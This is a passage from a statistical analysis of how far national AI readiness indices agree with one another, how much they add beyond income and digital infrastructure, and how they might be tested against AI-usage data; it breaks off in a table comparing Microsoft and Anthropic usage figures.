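Measures of the same quality should agree closely with one another (convergent validity) and less closely with measures of other qualities (discriminant validity). Two arithmetic tests, for example, should rank a class in nearly the same order, and a reading test should match either of them less closely. If the reading test matches just as well, all three may be measuring something broader, such as how much help the pupils get at home. An AI readiness index should therefore agree closely with other AI readiness indices and less closely with indices of internet access or good government.

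### Seven indices side by side

In *Are We Ready for AI?*, which first appeared as a working paper in November 2025, the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati correlated the scores of the four main indices and the OECD's Going Digital index. The average over the ten pairs was 0.47. Adding the AGILE Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI lowered it to 0.33. The working paper's summary concludes that "Indexes don't agree", and the 2026 version of *Are We Ready for AI?* repeats both averages. But the individual pairs differ enormously:

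| Pair | Correlation | Countries on the shorter list |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 | 174 |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 | 36 |
| AGILE and IMF | 0.72 | 40 |
| AGILE and Oxford Insights | 0.50 | 40 |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 | 36 |
| Tortoise and OECD Going Digital | 0.05 | 44 |
| Responsible AI and Stanford | −0.44 | 36 |

The summary also says that the rankings often disagree as much as they agree, but that would be true only of a correlation near zero. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the share of country pairs that two indices put in the same order is

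1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. A correlation of 0.47 means that about 66 percent of pairs are in the same order, and 0.33 means about 61 percent. For Oxford Insights and the IMF, the share is about 88 percent.

The averages also mix the two tests. The OECD's index measures digital development in general, and the Global Index on Responsible AI measures the protection of rights. A good readiness index should correlate only weakly with either, but in the average these low correlations count as disagreement. Of the 21 pairs among the seven indices, 11 include at least one of these two.

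Subject matter doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. Puerta Pereira groups the Stanford, Oxford and IMF indices together under development and adoption of AI, and puts the Global Index on Responsible AI in a separate group for governance. The correlation between the Stanford and IMF indices is only 0.32, even though they are in the same group.

### Estonia, China and the effect of size

Estonia and China show where much of the disagreement comes from. These are their ranks in *Are We Ready for AI?*:

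| Index | Countries | Estonia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise | 83 | 32 | 2 |
| Stanford | 36 | 32 | 2 |
| Oxford Insights | 188 | 21 | 23 |
| OECD Going Digital | 44 | 2 | 11 |
| IMF | 174 | 5 | 29 |
| AGILE | 40 | – | 1 |
| Responsible AI | 138 | 6 | 32 |

Estonia's ranks span 30 places, China's 31 and India's 61. These spreads can exaggerate disagreement because the indexes rank different numbers of countries. China's 32nd place among 138 countries on responsible AI would probably be higher on a list of 36. But Estonia's spread reflects a real disagreement, because a country ranked fifth in the world can't fall below fifth on a shorter list drawn from the same countries, and Stanford ranks Estonia 32nd.

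Levy Yeyati suggests that Estonia's ranks may reflect "implementation strength coupled with economic vulnerability". Population is a simpler explanation, because the Stanford and Tortoise indexes give weight to national totals, which hardly count in the AIPI. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and China about 1.4 billion.

A short calculation shows how much this can matter. A country's total number of AI researchers is its population times its researchers per person, so in logarithms

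log(total) = log(population) + log(researchers per person)

Suppose that large countries have neither more nor fewer researchers per person than small ones. The correlation between log(total) and log(researchers per person) is then

1/√(1 + k²)

where k is the standard deviation of log(population) divided by that of log(researchers per person). If the two vary equally, k is 1 and the correlation is 0.71. If population varies twice as much, it is 0.45, and if three times as much, 0.32.

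Stanford's list includes both Estonia and India, which has about a thousand times as many people. The number of AI researchers per person probably varies much less than population among the countries on the list, so a k of two or three is plausible. Two publishers could therefore use the same data, one as totals and the other per person, and get a correlation as low as the one between Stanford and the IMF. The exact match is a coincidence, since neither index uses only totals or only per-person figures.

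The same pattern appears when Levy Yeyati compares parts of the indices that cover similar topics:

| Topic | Oxford Insights and IMF | Tortoise and Stanford | Stanford and IMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and innovation | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Infrastructure | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Skills and education | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.02 |

Stanford's and the IMF's scores hardly agree in any area, even education. Tortoise's and Stanford's scores agree well on research but poorly on skills. Size can't explain the poor agreement on skills, so the two indexes probably count different things as skills.

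Across six of the indices, the scores for research and innovation have an average correlation of 0.58. Levy Yeyati interprets this as showing that the indices disagree even when they measure similar things. But half of the IMF's indicators for research and innovation are about economic openness, so the topics are less similar than their names suggest.

### What a short list does to a correlation

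Stanford, AGILE and the OECD's Going Digital index each cover 44 countries or fewer, most of them fairly rich. Fifteen of the 21 pairs include at least one of these three. Newer indices have the same limitation. For example, *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) uses OECD.AI Index scores for 38 countries, which don't include China.

Correlations between indexes are lower when the countries compared are similar, an effect known as range restriction. This is a familiar problem in research on hiring tests, because employers can measure job performance only among the people they hired. If they hired only high scorers, the test will seem to predict performance worse than it does among all applicants. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* notes that the underestimate grows as the spread of scores narrows.

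R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives a standard formula for estimating the full correlation from the restricted one. Solving it for the restricted correlation gives

r = Ru / √(1 − R² + R²u²)

Here R is the correlation across all countries, r is the correlation on the short list, and u is the standard deviation of scores on the short list divided by the standard deviation for all countries. For Oxford Insights and the IMF, R is 0.93. If the spread shrinks to 0.3 of its full width, then

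r = (0.93 × 0.3) / √(1 − 0.865 + 0.865 × 0.09) = 0.279 / 0.461 = 0.60

The correlation falls because the short list leaves out most of the large differences between countries, while the small disagreements between the indices stay the same size. If the spread between countries were half that of the full list, the correlation would be 0.78, and if it were a fifth, the correlation would be 0.45.

This probably explains part of the low correlation between Stanford's index and the IMF's, but not all of it. The spread of scores would have to shrink to about 13 percent of its full width for the correlation to fall from 0.93 to 0.32. The spread on Stanford's list is much wider than that, since the list includes both the United States and India, which are 28 points apart on the AIPI when its scores run from 0 to 100.

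The formula is only approximate here. It requires a straight-line relation and equal scatter along the line, as *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* points out. This version also assumes that cases were chosen by the score itself, but an index publisher may choose countries by something only loosely related to the score, such as OECD membership.

### Correlations that may be wrong

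Some of the lowest figures in *Are We Ready for AI?* are hard to reconcile with others in the same paper. Levy Yeyati writes that the Global Index on Responsible AI "barely correlates with the others". But that index's governance score correlates at 0.79 with Oxford Insights' governance score and 0.78 with the IMF's, and its capacities score correlates at 0.82 and 0.77 with their infrastructure scores. When the component scores of two indices correlate this strongly, their total scores usually do too.

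The −0.44 correlation with Stanford is also suspicious. In the two topics where the paper compares parts of these indices, the correlations are positive, at 0.37 and 0.28. Similarly, Tortoise and the OECD have a correlation of 0.05 overall but between 0.25 and 0.49 on comparable parts. Totals can correlate differently from their parts, so these figures could be correct. Some countries' scores may instead have ended up in the wrong rows of a spreadsheet, but only the underlying data could settle this.

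The paper also lists the United States as 17th on Stanford's index, despite giving it the highest score. The notes to one chart give the number of countries in the Oxford index as 364, which is more than exist. These slips don't affect the main pattern, but they are a reason not to base an argument on the −0.44 or the 0.05.

### Four digital indices in Europe

A European study found much closer agreement. Miškufová, Košíková and colleagues (2025), in *Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence*, compared the ranks of 29 European countries from 2019 to 2024. They used the Oxford index, the Network Readiness Index, IMD's World Digital Competitiveness Ranking, and the Digital Quality of Life Index from Surfshark, a company that sells internet privacy software. These were the rank correlations in 2024:

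| | Network Readiness | Digital Competitiveness | Digital Quality of Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Network Readiness | – | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Digital Competitiveness | – | – | 0.68 |

The average is 0.80. The researchers also report Kendall's coefficient of concordance (W), which measures agreement among all the rankings at once, from 0 for none to 1 for identical orders. It fell each year, from 0.94 in 2021 to 0.85 in 2024, so the indices agree somewhat less than they did, though still closely.

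The Digital Quality of Life Index agrees least with the others, probably because much of it is about the price and speed of internet connections. Its correlations with the Oxford index and network readiness might well be even lower if those two indices were not among its 14 indicators.

Miškufová and colleagues also conclude that the four indices produce significantly different rankings, but their test can't show this. The test statistic for 2024 is

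4 × 28 × W = 94.8

where 4 is the number of indices and 28 is the number of countries minus one. It therefore rises as the indices agree more, and four identical rankings would give the maximum, 112. A large value shows that some countries consistently rank above others, which is a form of agreement.

These results help show how much of the low agreement elsewhere comes from short lists. In Oxford Insights' 2023 scores, the standard deviation is about 7 points for the 29 countries and about 17 for all 193. At that ratio, about 0.44, the formula reduces a worldwide correlation of 0.93 to 0.74, which is close to the European average of 0.80. A short list of mostly rich countries can therefore reduce a high correlation to a moderate one, but it shouldn't reduce it to 0.32 unless the indices also differ in some other way, such as how they treat size.

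### Why close agreement can be weak evidence

The correlation of 0.93 between Oxford Insights and the IMF looks like strong support for both, and it does show that their different formulas lead to similar orders. But two indices can agree because they use the same data. At least seven of the 29 indicators that the IMF lists for the AIPI have a close counterpart in the 2023 Oxford index:

- mobile phone subscriptions
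- online government services
- digital skills
- science and engineering graduates
- women's share of those graduates
- research spending
- the effectiveness and accountability of government.

Together these carry about 28 percent of the AIPI's nominal weight. Both publishers use the same source for some of them, such as the World Bank's governance indicators. If the World Bank overrates a government, both indices will too, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

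As the earlier arithmetic on averages showed, two indices can also agree without sharing any data, as long as their indicators are closely correlated.

The European study allows a rough discriminant test, because it compares the Oxford index with the Network Readiness Index, which measures readiness for digital technology in general. Their rank correlation is 0.91, nearly as high as the Oxford index's correlation with the AIPI, even though the European study covers a much narrower range of countries. Adjusting for the narrower range would raise the 0.91 to roughly 0.98. Some of the agreement is built in, because Oxford Insights takes some of its data from the Network Readiness Index. Still, the Oxford index seems to agree with a general digital index at least as well as it does with another AI index, so it does badly on this test.

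*Artificial Intelligence Does Not Mature on Its Own* found a similar pattern in 17 Latin American countries, where four other indices together accounted for 95 percent of the variation in a regional AI index. Three of them measure innovation, communications technology and online government respectively, and the fourth measures AI readiness. With four predictors and only 17 countries, chance alone can produce a fairly good fit, but normally one far below 95 percent. The three general indices overlap so much with each other and with the AI readiness index that the study can't separate their contributions.

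The overlap may come from how publishers make these indices. Tero Erkkilä of the University of Helsinki examined the composition and data sources of global indices, and argues that AI rankings steer countries towards existing policies on economic competitiveness. An index built from commonly used international statistics will tend to rank countries in much the same order as other indices do, even if its subject is different. Scores on both the Oxford index and the AIPI also rise with national income, which could explain much of their agreement even if neither measured anything specific to AI.

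## Separating readiness from income and digital infrastructure

The headline finding when the IMF launched its AIPI dashboard was that rich countries are generally readier to adopt AI than poor ones, according to the launch text reproduced in infoDOCKET's *New Research Tool* (2024). Most readers could have guessed this, and a country's GDP per person and share of internet users are easy to look up, so it matters how much a readiness score adds to those two figures.

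### An older dispute about redundancy

In 1991 the economist Mark McGillivray argued that the Human Development Index, then a year old, was redundant. He found that it correlated so closely with its own components, and with income per person, that for most countries it added no insight beyond what income alone gave.

McGillivray and White (1993) qualified this in *Measuring development?*, concluding that what the index adds differs markedly between groups of countries. A correlation across all countries mostly reflects the huge gap between rich and poor ones, so it can hide a lot of disagreement among countries with similar incomes.

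Cahill (2005), in *Is the Human Development Index Redundant?*, found that many different sets of weights produced statistically identical indices, and that dropping one of the three components changed little. Cahill pointed out that this could mean either that the index is robust to the choice of weights or that it is largely redundant.

McGillivray later combined several non-income measures of well-being in *Measuring Non-Economic Well-Being Achievement*, removed the part that income could predict, and treated the remainder as a measure in its own right. On this view, an index is useful mainly for finding countries that do better or worse than their income predicts.

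Income is one of the three parts of the Human Development Index, so some of the index's correlation with income is built in. The AIPI's correlation with income can't be explained this way, because GDP per person isn't among its 29 indicators.

### How closely the AIPI follows income

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between the AIPI and the logarithm of GDP per person. Income therefore accounts for about 83 percent of the variation in the scores (0.91²).

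The remaining 17 percent still matters for individual countries. Mandon (2025), in *Beyond the AI Divide*, lists the AIPI scores of 125 economies, and their standard deviation is about 0.15. If income predicts the scores with a correlation of 0.91, the typical error is

0.15 × √(1 − 0.91²) = 0.06

A country's income indicates roughly where it ranks, but not its exact position. Kuwait, for example, has more than ten times India's GDP per person but a lower score on the AI Preparedness Index (0.46 compared with 0.49).

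These gaps between countries' scores and the scores their income predicts could be real differences in readiness or errors in the data. Finding out requires comparing them with another measure of AI.

### Removing income from a correlation

Garg and colleagues built such a measure with a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For each of 18,797 work tasks in each of 124 countries, they used the model to assess whether current technology could take over a substantial part of the task in a typical workplace there. If so, they also used it to assess whether AI was essential or ordinary software or machinery would be enough. The share of automatable tasks that need AI ranges from roughly 35 percent in the poorest countries to more than 70 percent in the richest.

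Across 117 countries, this share has a correlation of 0.90 with the AIPI, but much of that could reflect income. The correlation with log GDP per person is 0.92 for the share and 0.91 for the AIPI, so the two would have a correlation of 0.84 (0.91 × 0.92) even if they had nothing in common except income.

A partial correlation removes the part of each measure that income can predict, then correlates what is left:

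partial correlation = (r<sub>AW</sub> − r<sub>AY</sub> × r<sub>WY</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>AY</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>WY</sub>²))

Here A is the AIPI, W is the measure of AI-relevant work and Y is log GDP per person. The published figures give

(0.899 − 0.91 × 0.92) / √((1 − 0.828)(1 − 0.846)) = 0.062 / 0.162 = 0.38

Garg and colleagues calculated 0.42 from the full data. Rounding can explain nearly all of the difference. If the two correlations with income were 0.905 and 0.915, the formula would give 0.41. The result is sensitive to rounding because the formula's numerator is a small difference between two large numbers.

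With 117 countries, a partial correlation of 0.42 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.25 to 0.56, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the AIPI adds little to what income already explains. Income alone accounts for about 85 percent of the variation in AI-relevant work, and the AIPI accounts for 17 percent (0.42²) of the remaining 15 percent. Adding the AIPI therefore raises R-squared from 0.85 to about 0.87, an incremental validity of less than 0.03 on this test.

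Even that may be too generous, because the countries were not anonymous to the model. Its training text describes some countries as digital leaders, and the executives who answered the AIPI's opinion surveys may have read similar descriptions. A shared reputation would raise both measures above what income predicts. But random errors make up a larger share of the variation that remains after removing income, and they lower the partial correlation. These figures cannot show which effect is larger.

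### What each pillar adds

The table gives the same comparison for each pillar. The correlations with income in the last column are approximate, and all but the first come from working the formula backwards.

| | Correlation with AI-relevant work | After removing income | Correlation with income |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| Digital infrastructure | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Skills and labour market policy | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
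| Innovation and openness | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Regulation and ethics | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

The innovation and openness pillar adds almost nothing to income as a predictor of AI-relevant work. Garg and colleagues describe the pillar as closely tied to income in their sample, but it seems to have the weakest correlation with income of the four. Countries with similar incomes differ on this pillar, but those differences are unrelated to AI-relevant work, perhaps because half of its indicators concern economic openness. Mandon notes that the pillar may underrate China, which has innovated despite its trade and capital restrictions.

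Garg and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the AIPI and AI-relevant work within each income group. It is 0.72 among low-income, 0.84 among lower-middle-income, 0.90 among upper-middle-income and 0.50 among high-income countries.

These figures are much higher than 0.42, but income still varies within each group. The highest income in the World Bank's lower-middle band, for example, is about four times the lowest. If log income varied 0.3 times as much within a group as it does worldwide, a partial correlation of 0.42 would produce a correlation of about 0.60 within that group. The correlations in the two middle groups are clearly higher than that, so the AIPI is probably more informative about middle-income countries than the single worldwide figure suggests.

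The AIPI is less informative about rich countries. Garg and colleagues think this is because it approaches its ceiling there, but that seems doubtful. The highest score in Mandon's list is Singapore's 0.80 out of 1, and other high-income countries score as low as 0.46. Among high-income countries, the AIPI has a correlation of only 0.04 with a narrower measure, the share of automatable work that mainly consists of transforming information or making predictions. How much the index adds therefore depends on which countries a reader wants to compare, as McGillivray and White argued about the Human Development Index.

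### Why another study found a much weaker link

*Are We Ready for AI?* reports a far weaker relationship with income. Levy Yeyati predicted the scores of seven indices from log GDP per person and whether a country is in Latin America or the Caribbean. The paper also correlates GDP with the part of each index that covers innovation and research.

| Index | R-squared for the whole index | Correlation of the innovation part with GDP |
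|---|---|---|
| AI Preparedness Index | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Oxford Insights | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 0.36 | – |
| AGILE Index | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| OECD Going Digital | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Tortoise | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Stanford | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The low figures for Stanford and Tortoise are understandable, since both scores depend partly on a country's size and Stanford's list is short. Income is a very weak predictor of a country's place in Stanford's ranking, so the criticism that AI indexes are redundant doesn't apply to all of them.

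The AIPI figure is much harder to explain. An R-squared of 0.43 means the correlation with income is at most 0.66, compared with Garg and colleagues' 0.91. The paper cites GDP in current dollars, which doesn't adjust for local prices, but adjusting for them wouldn't change the order of countries nearly enough to cause such a gap.

Mandon's list provides an independent check, because it gives each economy's World Bank income group. The average AIPI score is 0.28 for low-income, 0.38 for lower-middle-income, 0.47 for upper-middle-income and 0.66 for high-income countries. Predicting each country's score from its group average gives an R-squared of 0.74. A country's exact income should predict its score at least about as well as its broad income group does, so 0.43 is almost certainly too low.

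The sample sizes suggest what went wrong. A chart in the paper compares 52 Latin American and Caribbean "countries" on the AIPI with 256 others. That makes 308, but the index covers only 174 economies. The totals for four other indices are also close to twice the number of countries they cover:

| Index | Observations in the chart | Countries covered, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights | 364 | 183 |
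| Global Index on Responsible AI | 274 | 138 |
| OECD Going Digital | 88 | 44 |
| AGILE Index | 78 | 40 |

For the OECD index, the chart's notes list five Latin American countries but give ten observations, with "some repeated entries". Most countries seem to appear twice in the spreadsheet.

If each country appeared twice with the right income, R-squared would stay the same, though the results would look more statistically certain than they are. But if some rows paired a country's score with another country's income, the correlation would fall. Randomly mismatching just over a quarter of the rows would reduce it from 0.91 to 0.66. This is a guess, since the regression may have used a different sample from the chart.

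The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports a correlation with GDP of at most 0.66 for the whole AIPI but 0.70 for the innovation pillar alone, even though the other three pillars follow income more closely than innovation does. Levy Yeyati calls the correlations with income "mostly rather weak" and concludes that higher income isn't necessarily a precondition for AI readiness. Garg and colleagues' correlation of 0.91 is the better figure for the AIPI.

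### Internet access is part of the index

A high correlation between the AIPI and internet access would prove little, because the IMF counts digital infrastructure as one of the index's four pillars.

A simple case shows how much of the correlation is built in. If all four pillars have the same spread, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the correlation between the overall score and any one pillar is

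√(1 + 3ρ) / 2

If the pillars were unrelated, ρ would be 0 and the overall score would still have a correlation of 0.5 with infrastructure. If ρ were 0.8, the correlation would be 0.92. It is fairer to correlate infrastructure with the average of the other three pillars, which gives 0.86 when ρ is 0.8 and, correctly, 0 when the pillars are unrelated. The IMF publishes the pillar scores, so anyone can do this for the real index.

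In Garg and colleagues' figures, digital infrastructure alone has a correlation of 0.91 with AI-relevant work, compared with 0.90 for the whole AIPI. After removing the effect of income, the correlations are 0.50 and 0.42. The samples differ by five countries, and the gaps are small enough to be chance. Still, averaging in the other three pillars doesn't seem to make the AIPI any better than infrastructure alone at identifying where work suits AI.

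That may partly reflect how the model rated the tasks. Its explanations of why technology could take over a task in one country but not another often mentioned digital records and connected systems. A test based on something less digital, such as whether displaced workers find new jobs, might favour the other pillars.

### The case against removing income

A defender of the AIPI could reply that it should rise with income, because rich countries can pay for the fibre networks, good universities and competent officials that count as readiness in the index. On this view, the correlation with income doesn't make the index redundant, just as measuring children's height is still useful even though age predicts it very well.

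On this view, controlling for income also removes real readiness. Suppose a country gets richer, spends the money on broadband, and its firms start using AI because of the broadband. If the country built about as much broadband as its income predicts, a partial correlation that controls for income attributes the whole effect to income. A partial correlation near zero would therefore show that broadband figures add little to a forecast that already uses income, not that broadband is useless.

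This is a good argument against calling the AIPI wrong, but it doesn't make the index more informative. A bank that already has a country's GDP learns little new from the score, even if the whole score reflects real readiness. But a ministry that wants to know whether its firms could use AI needs to know how much broadband and how many skilled workers the country has, however they were paid for.

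Income and AI readiness may also share underlying causes, such as good schools and stable government. Mandon tested 67 historical, political and economic variables, many from the 1960s, to see which best predict today's AIPI scores. The method, Bayesian model averaging, fits a huge number of regressions with different combinations of variables and gives more weight to those that fit well. Life expectancy in 1960 had a 99.8 percent probability of belonging in the model. The number of years a country had been open to trade came next with 95 percent, although Mandon warns that the AIPI itself includes trade openness. Revolutions and coups, which are associated with lower scores, had 69 percent. Income per person in 1960 had only 0.5 percent, so it added almost nothing once the other variables were included.

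Life expectancy in 1960 has no direct effect on AI, but it is probably a proxy for decades of better health, schooling and administration. This suggests that the AIPI largely measures a country's long-term development, little of which a government can change within one term.

### Countries that score above their prediction

Mandon, an economist at the World Bank, also looked for countries that are readier than their circumstances predict, but used economic complexity instead of income to predict AIPI scores. Complexity measures how varied and sophisticated a country's exports and research are, on the assumption that countries that make many advanced products have a lot of knowledge to draw on. Across 125 economies, complexity predicts AIPI scores with an R-squared of 0.79, or 0.70 when economies with larger populations count for more.

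Mandon fitted a separate line for each group of economies. An economy counts as an overperformer if its AIPI score is above the line's prediction and also above a threshold close to its group's average.

| Group | Threshold | Overperformers |
|---|---|---|
| All 125 economies | 0.7 | Australia, Denmark, Finland, Hong Kong, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, South Korea |
| 69 middle-income economies | 0.5 | Albania, China, Costa Rica, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Ukraine |
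| 43 low- and lower-middle-income economies | 0.4 | Ghana, India, Morocco, Rwanda, Sri Lanka, Tunisia, Viet Nam |

The study's text names these 24 countries, but the labels in its appendix differ from the text for eight economies. The labels leave out China, India and Malaysia, and include Brazil, Georgia, Kenya, the Kyrgyz Republic and Lebanon, all five of which score below their predictions. The scores in the appendix support the text, so the labels are probably a mistake.

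Mandon later drew a stronger conclusion in *AI readiness is a policy choice*, a post for the World Bank's development blog. Mandon wrote that scores above the line reveal "the fingerprints of deliberate policy choices" and presented Rwanda, the only low-income country among the 24, as proof that poor countries can do much better than expected.

The gap between a country's actual and predicted scores, called the residual, reflects everything the prediction leaves out. That includes policy, but also geography, history, errors in the index or the predictor, and any curve in a relationship that the analyst modeled as a straight line. Some countries will always score higher than predicted, even if policy makes no difference. Mandon reports that the overperformers' scores are significantly higher than predicted, but a group chosen for exceeding its predicted scores will nearly always pass such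 a test.

The choice of predictor also affects which countries score higher than predicted. The seven largest gaps in Mandon's list are for Kazakhstan, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Mongolia, Azerbaijan, Lithuania and Oman. Five of these are major exporters of oil, gas or minerals. Such exports count as simple, so complexity predicts a low AIPI score, but the money they bring in can pay for broadband and schools. Kazakhstan scores 0.55, while complexity predicts 0.39. It is one of the richer upper-middle-income countries, so a prediction based on income would probably leave a much smaller gap.

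### What Rwanda's score shows

Rwanda scores 0.437, which is 0.049 above the 0.388 that complexity predicts. This gap isn't unusual. Nine of the other 42 economies in its group have larger positive gaps, including three low-income countries: Mali (0.073), Burkina Faso (0.069) and Togo (0.066). These three aren't on the list of overperformers because they score below 0.4, a threshold that comes from a group made up mostly of lower-middle-income countries. Rwanda was the only low-income country that could have qualified, whatever the predictions were, because the next highest, Uganda, scores 0.354.

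Rwanda stands out among countries of similar income. The other 11 low-income countries in the list average 0.27, and Rwanda's score is above even the lower-middle-income average of 0.38. Government policy may well be part of the reason. Mandon's study mentions effective tax collection and a government able to push through bold reforms, which could plausibly have raised several of the index's indicators.

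The AI policies that the World Bank post highlights are a much less likely explanation. The post credits Rwanda with a dedicated Responsible AI Office and privacy laws that meet international standards. But neither counts towards the AIPI, and the executives' opinions in the index's regulation pillar most likely date from 2019 or earlier, while Rwanda adopted its national AI policy in 2023. Several other policies in the study also came after the scores they are meant to explain. For example, Malaysia opened its national AI office in December 2024, and Kazakhstan's AI plan starts in 2024.

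Rwanda's gap is also small enough to depend on a few opinions. If Rwanda scored 20 points lower (out of 100) on both regulation indicators, the gap would disappear.

The post also calls regulation and ethics the top driver of overperformance in every income group. In Mandon's study, though, digital infrastructure contributes most to the scores of the upper-middle-income overperformers, at 28.8 percent, compared with 24.5 percent for regulation. These percentages are shares of the overperformers' total scores, so they don't explain why those countries overperform. Regulation could make up the same share of the score in countries that don't.

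On this basis, the post advises governments to "start with governance, not infrastructure". Opening an AI governance office wouldn't directly raise a country's AIPI score, though an office is cheap and may be worth having for other reasons. In Garg and colleagues' data, infrastructure has the closest link to AI-relevant work after accounting for income.

Residuals are useful for choosing which countries to study. A ministry in Uganda could learn more from Rwanda than from Singapore, as the post suggests, although it also warns that countries can't simply copy each other's models. The ministry could first check whether Rwanda stays above the line when income replaces complexity, since the World Bank's *Beyond The AI Divide* package includes the study's code and all the study's data sources are public. Researchers could credit a particular policy only if a country's gap widened after the policy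 took effect and didn't widen in similar countries without it. They can't test this yet because the IMF has published AIPI scores only for 2023.

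## Testing the rankings against AI adoption

One year of AIPI scores is too little to study change, but it is enough to test whether the scores predict AI use, because companies now publish usage figures up to the middle of 2026. If the index measures readiness to adopt AI, countries that scored higher in 2023 should use more AI now. To be useful, the scores should also predict use better than income does.

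### What a fair test needs

A fair test must meet four conditions. The first is that the score comes before the outcome. The 2023 AIPI meets this condition for AI use in 2026. The 2025 Oxford index doesn't meet it for AI use in 2025, because anyone scoring countries that year could already see which ones had taken up AI.

The second condition is that the score doesn't already include the outcome. The 2025 Oxford index has one pillar for public sector adoption and another that partly covers the spread of AI, so it would partly be predicting itself. None of the AIPI's 29 indicators measures AI use. But there can still be overlap if estimates of AI use factor in infrastructure, which also counts toward readiness scores.

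The third condition is that the baseline, the simpler forecast that the readiness score has to improve on, includes income. The AIPI is so closely correlated with income that it will correlate with nearly anything rich countries have more of.

The fourth is that researchers check the forecast on countries they left out when fitting it. Adding a predictor to a regression never lowers R-squared, even if the predictor is a column of random numbers. On average, a useless predictor raises it by

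(1 − R²) / (n − k)

where R² is the figure before the addition, n is the number of countries and k is the number of coefficients already in the model, including the constant. With 30 countries and an R-squared of 0.60 from income alone, random numbers would add about 0.014 (0.40/28). To avoid this, researchers can use cross-validation, leaving out one country at a time and forecasting it from the rest. A useless predictor usually makes those forecasts slightly worse.

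### Four ways to count AI use

Four organisations publish figures that could serve as the outcome.

| Source | What it counts | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product | 147 economies | Estimated from Windows computers |
| Anthropic | Use of its chatbot Claude per working-age person | 95 to 114 countries in recent studies | One company's product |
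| OpenAI | Rank by consumer ChatGPT messages per person | 88 to 112 countries in recent studies | Ranks only, no rates |
| Eurostat | Share of firms with at least ten employees that use any AI | 23 countries in the Garg study | Europe only |

Of these sources, only Microsoft estimates what share of a population uses AI. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) covers its newest release, from September. *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026), from the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์, gives the figures for the second quarter of 2026: 18.8 percent for the world, 73.3 percent for the United Arab Emirates and 64.3 percent for Singapore.

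Nobody asked these people whether they use AI. Microsoft works the figure out from Windows computers that send it usage data, by a method that Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, set out:

share using AI = share of Microsoft users who use AI × access to a computer × mobile adjustment

To get the first term, they count how many people with at least 90 minutes of use a month visit sites such as ChatGPT or Gemini. In some countries, particularly in parts of Europe, most users refuse to send data. When a country's opt-in rate is below average, the researchers mix its figure with the world average. For example, if the world average is 15 percent, a country with a raw figure of 40 percent and half the average opt-in rate gets 27.5 percent (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 15). This probably lowers the figures for some of the countries that readiness indices rate highly.

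The second term is a bigger problem for a test of readiness. Suppose 40 percent of Microsoft's users visit AI sites in each of two countries, but the factor for computer access is 1 in one country and 0.3 in the other. The estimates for desktop use are then 40 and 12 percent, and the whole gap comes from the difference in computer access. The adjustment is reasonable, because people without a computer can't use AI on one. But an index that gives points for broadband will predict the gap partly because Microsoft's formula creates it.

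The mobile adjustment assumes that AI use divides between phones and computers as web traffic does overall. Misra and colleagues say this is hard to check, and it matters most in poor countries, where many people go online only by phone.

Microsoft also lacks enough data for some countries, so Misra and colleagues combined eight East African countries, including Ethiopia, Tanzania and Uganda, into one region. Several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa therefore have identical values, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). A test that treated them as separate data points would count one estimate several times. Estonia was also below the researchers' threshold of two million people, so its absence from Microsoft's list of the top 25 isn't evidence against its fifth place on the AIPI.

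Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the figures also leave out AI features inside other software, such as office programs, so a clerk who uses a spreadsheet's built-in assistant may not count as a user.

Anthropic publishes a usage index, which Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. The index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so 1 means average use. In a sample of a million conversations from August 2025, Israel scored 7.0, Singapore 4.57, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.20. The index measures the amount of use, not the number of users, so one programmer who works with Claude all day can outweigh several people who try it once. Coding made up 36 percent of the sample. The index also understates AI use in countries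 where another chatbot is more popular. Newer releases cover a week in February 2026 and the months of April and May.

OpenAI ranks countries by ChatGPT messages per person but doesn't publish the underlying rates. Researchers can therefore test whether a readiness score puts countries in the same order, but not whether it reflects the size of the gaps between them. The data cover only consumer accounts, so they exclude companies' use of business subscriptions.

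Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveys firms about their use of AI. The survey measures adoption at work better than chatbot traffic does, but it counts a firm that uses one AI tool the same as a firm that has rebuilt its business around AI. It also covers few countries, all in one region, so even a good readiness score could correlate only modestly with the results.

These sources don't agree well on rich countries. The table gives Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026 and Anthropic's for August 2025. Microsoft's figure for Japan comes from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家, and its other figures come from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

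| Country | Share using AI (Microsoft) | Claude usage index (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 63.4% | 4.57 |
| France | 47.8% | 1.94 |
| New Zealand | 43.0% | 4.05 |
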